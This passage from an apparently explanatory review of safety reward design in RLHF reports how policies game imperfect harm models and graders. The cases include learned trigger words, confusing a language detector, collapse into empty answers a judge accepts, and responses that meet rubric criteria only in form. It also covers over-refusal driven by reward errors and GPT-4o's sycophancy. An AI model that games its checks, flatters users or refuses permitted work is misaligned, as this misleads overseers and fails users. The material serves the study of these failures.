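| Accepts any answer with "python" | Decimal arithmetic | 0.6% | 85.6% |

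In the two coding runs, the errors weakened the signal equally, to 30% of its normal strength, but wrong acceptances did more damage. Random errors aren't always mild either, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards.

The two keywords had different effects because the policy learned the style associated with each word. With "Certainly", it opened politely and then did mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", it wrote program-like text and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the "conditional advantage", the average true advantage (the standardized score under the perfect checker) of responses that contain the trigger. Frequent triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and those with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, because correct answers without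 them received more reward.

Harmlessness training may offer less of that last protection. In arithmetic, a bad response with a rare trigger earns reward only because of the checker's mistake. A harmful answer that the harm model misses can also earn a high helpfulness reward, which could lead the model to keep producing such answers until they become common.

Another test shows that a lower initial error rate can go with worse results. A checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one caused a plateau. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range so that the checker accepted near misses on one side only. It made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse, apparently because the errors all pushed the policy the same way.

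Policies can also learn to avoid wrong rejections. When the checker rejected every answer in English, it at first rejected nearly all correct answers. One model recovered by switching to Chinese, and the other learned to confuse the language detector. Egashira and colleagues note that a policy cannot escape this way if the checker rejects every answer in a subject area. Likewise, a policy can rephrase to avoid a harm model's false alarms about a word, but not those about a topic.

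Some policies also find errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run scored by a language-model judge in which 94% of outputs became the same stock opening phrase. In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which the judge accepted. However, a planted trigger that worked only half the time went unexploited.

These experiments measure correct answers under a single reward, so they don't compare an adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty. But they suggest that developers can't use a harm model's average error rate to choose between the two.

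### Rules that a response meets in form only

Rule-based rewards have a different weakness, which is that a response can satisfy the wording of a rule without serving its purpose. The evidence comes from training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language-model judge checks one by one. Most of this work is about the quality of open-ended answers rather than harmlessness.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of true quality, biases such as favoring long answers, and random noise. In this model, reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias term. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks reward hacking by scoring the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger one, and by counting the criteria that only the training judge marks as satisfied. A constant bias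 in either judge does not widen the gap between their scores, so the relevant measure is whether the gap grows. *MetaRubric* (2026) measures "vacuous credit", the credit a response gets for meeting a criterion without the substance behind it.

A stronger judge helps only with the judge's own mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained with strong judges scored higher on the rubric but got worse at things the rubric didn't list, such as factual precision and conciseness. When judges compared responses without the rubric, even the most successful policy won only 37.6% of comparisons against its starting model.

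Mu and colleagues' harmlessness rules probably leave fewer such gaps, since they penalize disallowed content directly and keep a separate helpfulness reward. But they cover only the kinds of harm in the content policy. Problems are more likely with harmless requests, where the trained model could avoid the wording of a refusal but still give an evasive or nearly empty answer. A weak grader might accept that answer as complete, and a test that counts refusals would record it as compliance. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens, so the weak-grader experiment, which found a stable harm rate and rising over-refusal, may have missed part of the effect.

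### Why the drift penalty may not be enough

All three schemes normally rely on the drift penalty to keep the policy away from responses that the harm model misjudges. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping training early. Policies at the same distance from the starting policy had about the same gold score with or without the penalty, though the researchers warned that this might depend on the training settings. Dai, Chen and colleagues found that this distance is a poor guide to where a reward model is reliable. With the drift penalty, over-optimization began at distances where their own method still improved the gold score.

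Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more serious limitation when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that larger errors become less likely more slowly than under any exponential decay. A policy can then get an arbitrarily high learned reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model, without actually being any better than that model.

A calculation shows how this could happen with harm scores. Suppose the chance that the harm model underestimates a response's harm by more than $t$ is $1/t^2$. If the policy raises the chance of an underestimate above 100 from one in 10,000 to one in 100, its average estimated harm falls by more than 1, at a KL divergence of 0.036. Exploiting larger errors requires less divergence: raising the chance of an underestimate above 1,000 from one in a million to one in 1,000 also lowers average estimated harm by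 more than 1, at a divergence of only 0.006. If the chance were $e^{-t}$, lowering average estimated harm by about 1 would require a divergence of 0.94 using underestimates above 100 and 0.99 using those above 1,000.

Such errors also make safety compensation worse under a limit on average harm, because one extremely low harm score can offset the high scores of many openly harmful responses. RePO avoids this by constraining each response separately.

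Kwa and colleagues examined two general reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed, which suggests the errors were too. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in reward. (The paper reports 0.026, but its own figures give 0.019.) They didn't test cost models. Light tails also guarantee a good outcome only if the errors are independent of true quality, which they think is probably false in practice.

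A bounded score, such as a probability from CS-RLHF's cost model or a rule grader, rules out the heavy-tailed case, but Safe RLHF's costs have no fixed bounds. Bounds don't prevent ordinary over-optimization. In the selection example, every score lies between 0 and 1, and the policy still gives harmful responses 87% of the time.

### Retraining the harm model between rounds

Developers can also label responses from the partly trained policy and use them to refit the harm model. In the selection example, 200 responses from the starting policy would include about two of the harmful answers that the harm model doesn't recognize. When one response is kept from every 64, 200 kept responses would include about 95 of them, enough for the harm model to learn from.

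*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tests this remedy for general reward models. Retraining the reward model between rounds reduced over-optimization, but the benefit leveled off after about three rounds, the number Safe RLHF used. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, presumably because a policy carried over from the previous round keeps the behavior it learned from the old reward model's mistakes.

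Occasional correction may not be enough for the worst errors. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with the perfect one at regular intervals. Doing so every tenth step largely repaired the runs that would otherwise have plateaued. The "python" run still collapsed when the replacements were infrequent, and preventing this required one every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

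In rule-based training, developers can revise the criteria as well as the judge. *MetaRubric* rewrites the criteria during training, using the policy's latest errors, while preserving the criteria's original intent. In constrained training, developers can also use fresh human labels to check how much true harm a given average score now represents, and so whether the limit needs to change.

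## What developers report from their own training runs

Companies that train assistants for release sometimes explain how a harm signal went wrong or why they replaced it. Their accounts cover larger training runs than most academic experiments do, but they usually lack a comparison run that differs in only one respect, so they are closer to case reports than to experiments. Most of these companies also combined helpfulness and harm in ways that don't exactly match any of the three schemes, so the effect of a false alarm or a miss must be calculated separately for each formula. The calculations below use invented scores.

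### A reward model that overrated refusals

When OpenAI first trained a policy on human safety data, the policy got a perfect safety score but refused every request in the evaluation set that it should have answered. The policy from the second attempt refused about 15% of harmless requests in the human evaluation.

This run used one reward model for both helpfulness and safety, with no separate harm model. Safety comparisons made up 1% of its training data. For each safety prompt, annotators collected and rated four responses. Mu and colleagues had asked for diverse responses but hadn't specified how often a harmless request should come with a badly rated refusal. Only a third of the harmless requests did, so the training data contained three times as many well-rated refusals as badly rated ones.

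As a result, it gave refusals of harmless requests almost the same average score as helpful answers. A near tie could still lead the policy to refuse everything, because a stock refusal gets the same score every time, while answers vary in quality. The policy also got a clear reward for refusing harmful requests, and that habit can spread to harmless ones. The earlier calculations showed that errors cause over-refusal when they favor refusals over answers, as they did here.

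To repair the data, the team wrote about 50 refusals. For every harmless request, they replaced one of the responses ranked below the best answer with one of these refusals. The retrained policy no longer refused everything. Some of its remaining over-refusal might come from the reward model learning to recognize those 50 refusals rather than refusals in general, but nobody tested this.

The team apparently changed only the comparison data, so this before-and-after result is more informative than most case reports. It shows that a gap in 1% of a reward model's data can determine how the policy responds to a whole class of requests. Mu and colleagues argue that rule-based rewards avoid this problem because the grader penalizes an unwanted refusal as soon as the policy produces one. That holds only if the request is graded under the compliance rules and the grader can distinguish a refusal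 from an answer.

The run also can't show what a constraint or a fixed penalty would have done, since both rely on a separate helpfulness reward to discourage over-refusal.

### Switching between two scores

*Llama 2* (2023) describes an older design, from Meta, that uses only one of two scores for each response. A safety model gives a score $R_s$ and a helpfulness model a score $R_h$, both between 0 and 1, with higher scores for better responses. The reward is

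$$R_c=\begin{cases}R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s<0.15,\\ R_h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Training then converts the result to log-odds and standardizes it.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold missed 45% of the unsafe responses. In Meta's safety data, 35% of response pairs contained two unsafe responses and 18% contained one, so 44% of all responses were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, about 5% of its safe responses also scored below 0.15.

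Suppose that, for an untagged prompt, an answer has a helpfulness score of 0.9, a refusal has 0.1, and any response the safety model flags has a safety score of 0.05. In log-odds, these are 2.2, −2.2 and −2.9. A false alarm lowers a harmless answer's reward from 2.2 to −2.9, below the reward for refusing. A miss raises a harmful answer's reward from −2.9 to 2.2. If errors were random, the policy would keep answering harmless requests until the false-alarm rate passed about 85%, but it would start answering harmful ones once the miss rate passed about 15%. The miss rate at Meta's threshold was three times that, so in this example the threshold wouldn't stop the policy from answering untagged harmful requests.

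For a tagged prompt, the formula ignores helpfulness. If a harmless answer and a refusal would both score 0.95 for safety, a single false alarm that lowers the answer's score makes refusing the higher-scoring choice. A miss does less damage, because a harmful answer wrongly scored 0.95 only ties with the refusal. The formula therefore tends towards harm on untagged prompts and over-refusal on tagged ones. Meta may have reduced the over-refusal by making 10% of the safety model's training data helpfulness data, which improved the model's accuracy on pairs where both responses were safe.

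Meta also varied the amount of safety data, training six models on about 900,000 helpfulness examples and anywhere from none to all of about 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, the average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level, but false refusals became more common. Even with all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. That average can hide over-refusal, because the rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a kind of candy.

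This experiment may not test the switching formula. *Llama 2* presents the experiment as part of reinforcement learning but also says the models followed the recipe for supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use rewards. Meta also doesn't report a run that combined the same two scores differently, so the false refusals can't be attributed to the switch.

To check whether the policy was exploiting its reward models, Meta also scored responses with a more general reward model. The scores did not diverge, and Meta thought this might be because it kept updating the reward models with responses from the latest policy.

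### Rewarding safety alone

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the clearest comparison of two reward formulas. Qwen3Guard is a safety classifier that labels text safe, unsafe or controversial. The Qwen team used the 4-billion-parameter version as the harm model when training the policy Qwen3-4B.

In the "guard-only" version, a response earned 1 if the classifier labeled both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The "hybrid" version added a helpfulness reward model, whose score is written $W$ here:

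$$r=\begin{cases}\min(-10,\,W) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe,}\\ \min(-5,\,W) & \text{if the answer is a refusal,}\\ W & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An unsafe response can't score above −10, however helpful it is, and a refusal can't score above −5.

The team tested the policies on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, and used two other models to judge safety. The rates in the table are percentages, and "thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

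| Mode | Reward | Safe, larger Qwen model as judge | Safe, WildGuard as judge | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | Before training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 |
| Without thinking | Guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Without thinking | Hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 |
| With thinking | Before training | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 |
| With thinking | Guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 |
| With thinking | Hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 |

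A high refusal rate is partly appropriate here, since nine in ten prompts were harmful. But if the rate covers all 2,210 prompts, 96.6% is about 2,135 refusals, so the guard-only policy must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless prompts without thinking and at least 104 with it.

This can happen even if the classifier makes no mistakes. Under the guard-only reward, a good answer and a refusal both get 1, so the reward doesn't favor answering. The training prompts were also all harmful, so training included no requests the policy should answer. False alarms would favor refusing, because with a 1% chance of one, an answer gets 0.99 on average, while a refusal that never triggers one gets 1. Misses don't favor harmful answers, because a harmful answer that the classifier passes gets the same reward as a refusal.

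The hybrid reward is much less sensitive to false alarms. Suppose an answer has a helpfulness score of 3 and a refusal has −1, which the formula lowers to −5. A false alarm lowers a harmless answer's score from 3 to −10, but refusing scores better on average only when the false-alarm rate exceeds 62%. A miss raises a harmful answer's score from −10 to 3, and answering harmful requests scores better on average than refusing once the miss rate exceeds 38%. Without the penalty for refusals, these thresholds would be 31% for false alarms and 69% for misses, so the penalty protects against over-refusal but makes misses more dangerous.

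Unlike Mu and colleagues' rules, the hybrid reward penalizes refusals even when the request is harmful, so the policy has to respond safely in another way, such as by giving general information. After hybrid training without thinking, the policy refused even less often than before, yet both judges rated it much safer. The larger Qwen model still rated about one response in seven unsafe, compared with one in fifty for WildGuard.

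The refusal classifier also makes mistakes. On one public test, about one in six responses it labeled as refusals weren't refusals. If this happens during training, a careful, safe answer can be penalized as a refusal.

The two versions differ in too many ways to show which change prevented the mass refusals. The hybrid version added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusals. It may also have treated controversial responses more leniently, since only unsafe responses appear in its formula, while the guard-only version also counts controversial ones as not safe. A run with the helpfulness score but no refusal penalty would have helped separate these effects.

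### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI changed its approach for GPT-5. It had previously trained models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the older model o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off pyrotechnics, but refused without offering any other help when the same question was worded slightly more suspiciously.

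The new method, called safe-completion training, scores the response instead:

$$r=h\times s.$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 for a response that follows the content policy, 0 for a severe violation, and in between for a minor one. The helpfulness score $h$, also between 0 and 1, is higher when the response does what the user asked or helps indirectly, such as by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative.

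Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness score of 0.9, a safe alternative 0.5 and a bare refusal 0.1. If a false alarm gives a harmless full answer a safety score of 0, its reward falls from 0.9 to 0 and the safe alternative becomes the best choice, so the user gets less help than they should but not a bare refusal. If a miss gives a harmful full answer a safety score of 1, its reward rises from 0 to 0.9 and it beats the safe alternative.

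With random errors of this size, the policy fully answers harmless requests until the false-alarm rate exceeds 44%, and fully answers harmful ones once the miss rate exceeds 56%. If the only alternative were a bare refusal, those thresholds would be 89% and 11%. Credit for safe alternatives therefore makes the policy much less likely to exploit misses, but it also makes the policy switch to partial help at a lower false-alarm rate.

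When the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, offset and scale errors also have the opposite effects from those they have under a fixed penalty. Halving every safety score halves every reward and leaves the best response unchanged. Adding a constant to every safety score can change the best response, because an unsafe answer then earns credit in proportion to its helpfulness.

Yuan and colleagues trained two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training. They compared the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. The safe-completion model was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes and about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with crime, as you would expect if partial answers sometimes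 reveal too much. Its unsafe responses tended to be less harmful than those of the refusal-trained model.

People who hadn't seen OpenAI's content policy also compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illegal behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses and 87% of the other model's as safe. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

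These results support safe-completion training as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of multiplying the two scores. The method also changed the fine-tuning examples used before reinforcement learning, and no run added the scores instead. Yuan and colleagues also didn't weaken either scoring model, so the experiment doesn't test the calculated tolerance for errors.

The helpfulness results don't give an over-refusal rate either. On the automatic four-point scale, a bare refusal gets the lowest score even for a malicious request, and the average covers only safe responses. This average rose by more than one point on malicious requests, which mostly shows that the model offered safe alternatives instead of bare refusals. The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 showed larger safety gains, of 9 to 10 percentage points, on ambiguous and malicious requests, but those models differ in much more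 than their safety training.

### Adding a reward that weakens an existing one

Even an accurate safeguard can fail if other parts of the reward change. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, agree with their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions, a tendency known as sycophancy. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

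The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable responses, so the new reward probably made the model more agreeable.

This can happen without any new error in the primary reward. Suppose that reward favors a candid response over a flattering one by 1 point, while user ratings favor the flattering response by 1.5. If the ratings have a weight of 0.5, the candid response still leads by 0.25, but at a weight of 0.8 it trails by 0.2. Any safeguard with a fixed weight can fail this way, including a fixed penalty and a rule-based reward, though developers can refit the rule-based weights after adding a new term.

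An adaptive multiplier could respond to a behavior during training, but only if the harm model measures it. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, and its other tests looked good, including trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

OpenAI's account supports the view that the added reward weakened a safeguard, but it doesn't establish that this reward was the main cause. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the same update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. In the post, OpenAI reports no run that left out only the user ratings. In another post about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to change both its training techniques and its system prompts (standing instructions the model receives before a conversation), so a later improvement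 wouldn't identify the cause either.

### Refusal rates in 2026 system cards

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, give newer figures but less detail about training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares five of the company's models on harmful and harmless requests in seven languages. It gives separate results for the model alone and for the model in the Claude.ai app, which adds a system prompt. Both sets exclude other safeguards, such as the monitoring Anthropic uses in its products.

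| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests, model alone | Over-refusal, model alone | Harmless responses to harmful requests, Claude.ai | Over-refusal, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 98.51% | 0.49% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.03% | not available | not available |
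| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 0.35% | 98.79% | 0.55% |

Every model available in the app was safer there than on its own, but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. A system prompt can therefore shift the balance without retraining, so a finished product's refusal rate is a poor guide to errors in the harm model used to train it. For Opus 5, the prompt may not explain the whole difference, because the app always has thinking turned on, while the figures for the model alone average results with thinking on and off.

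Outside the app, Sonnet 5 over-refused most often but had the second-lowest rate of harmless responses. Mythos 5 did better on both measures, so the results don't show a simple trade-off between over-refusal and harmlessness.

Most of Opus 5's measured failures were harmful responses, not refusals. Anthropic attributes the model's slightly lower safety score mainly to conversations about illegal drugs and disordered eating, where it sometimes gave too much practical detail. It was also more likely to produce harmful content when users presented requests as fiction or mockups. A harm model that misses harm in helpful-sounding or fictional text could cause failures like these, but so could a lack of suitable training prompts. The card's description of training mentions the values in Anthropic's published constitution but no graders or reward weights, so it doesn't show which explanation is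 right.

Anthropic reports that in tests of its coding tool, Claude Code, on cyber-related requests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 rarely over-refused on the topics tested, but some of their responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models. Anthropic largely dealt with this problem by changing the system prompt in its app, and it plans to address it when training future models.
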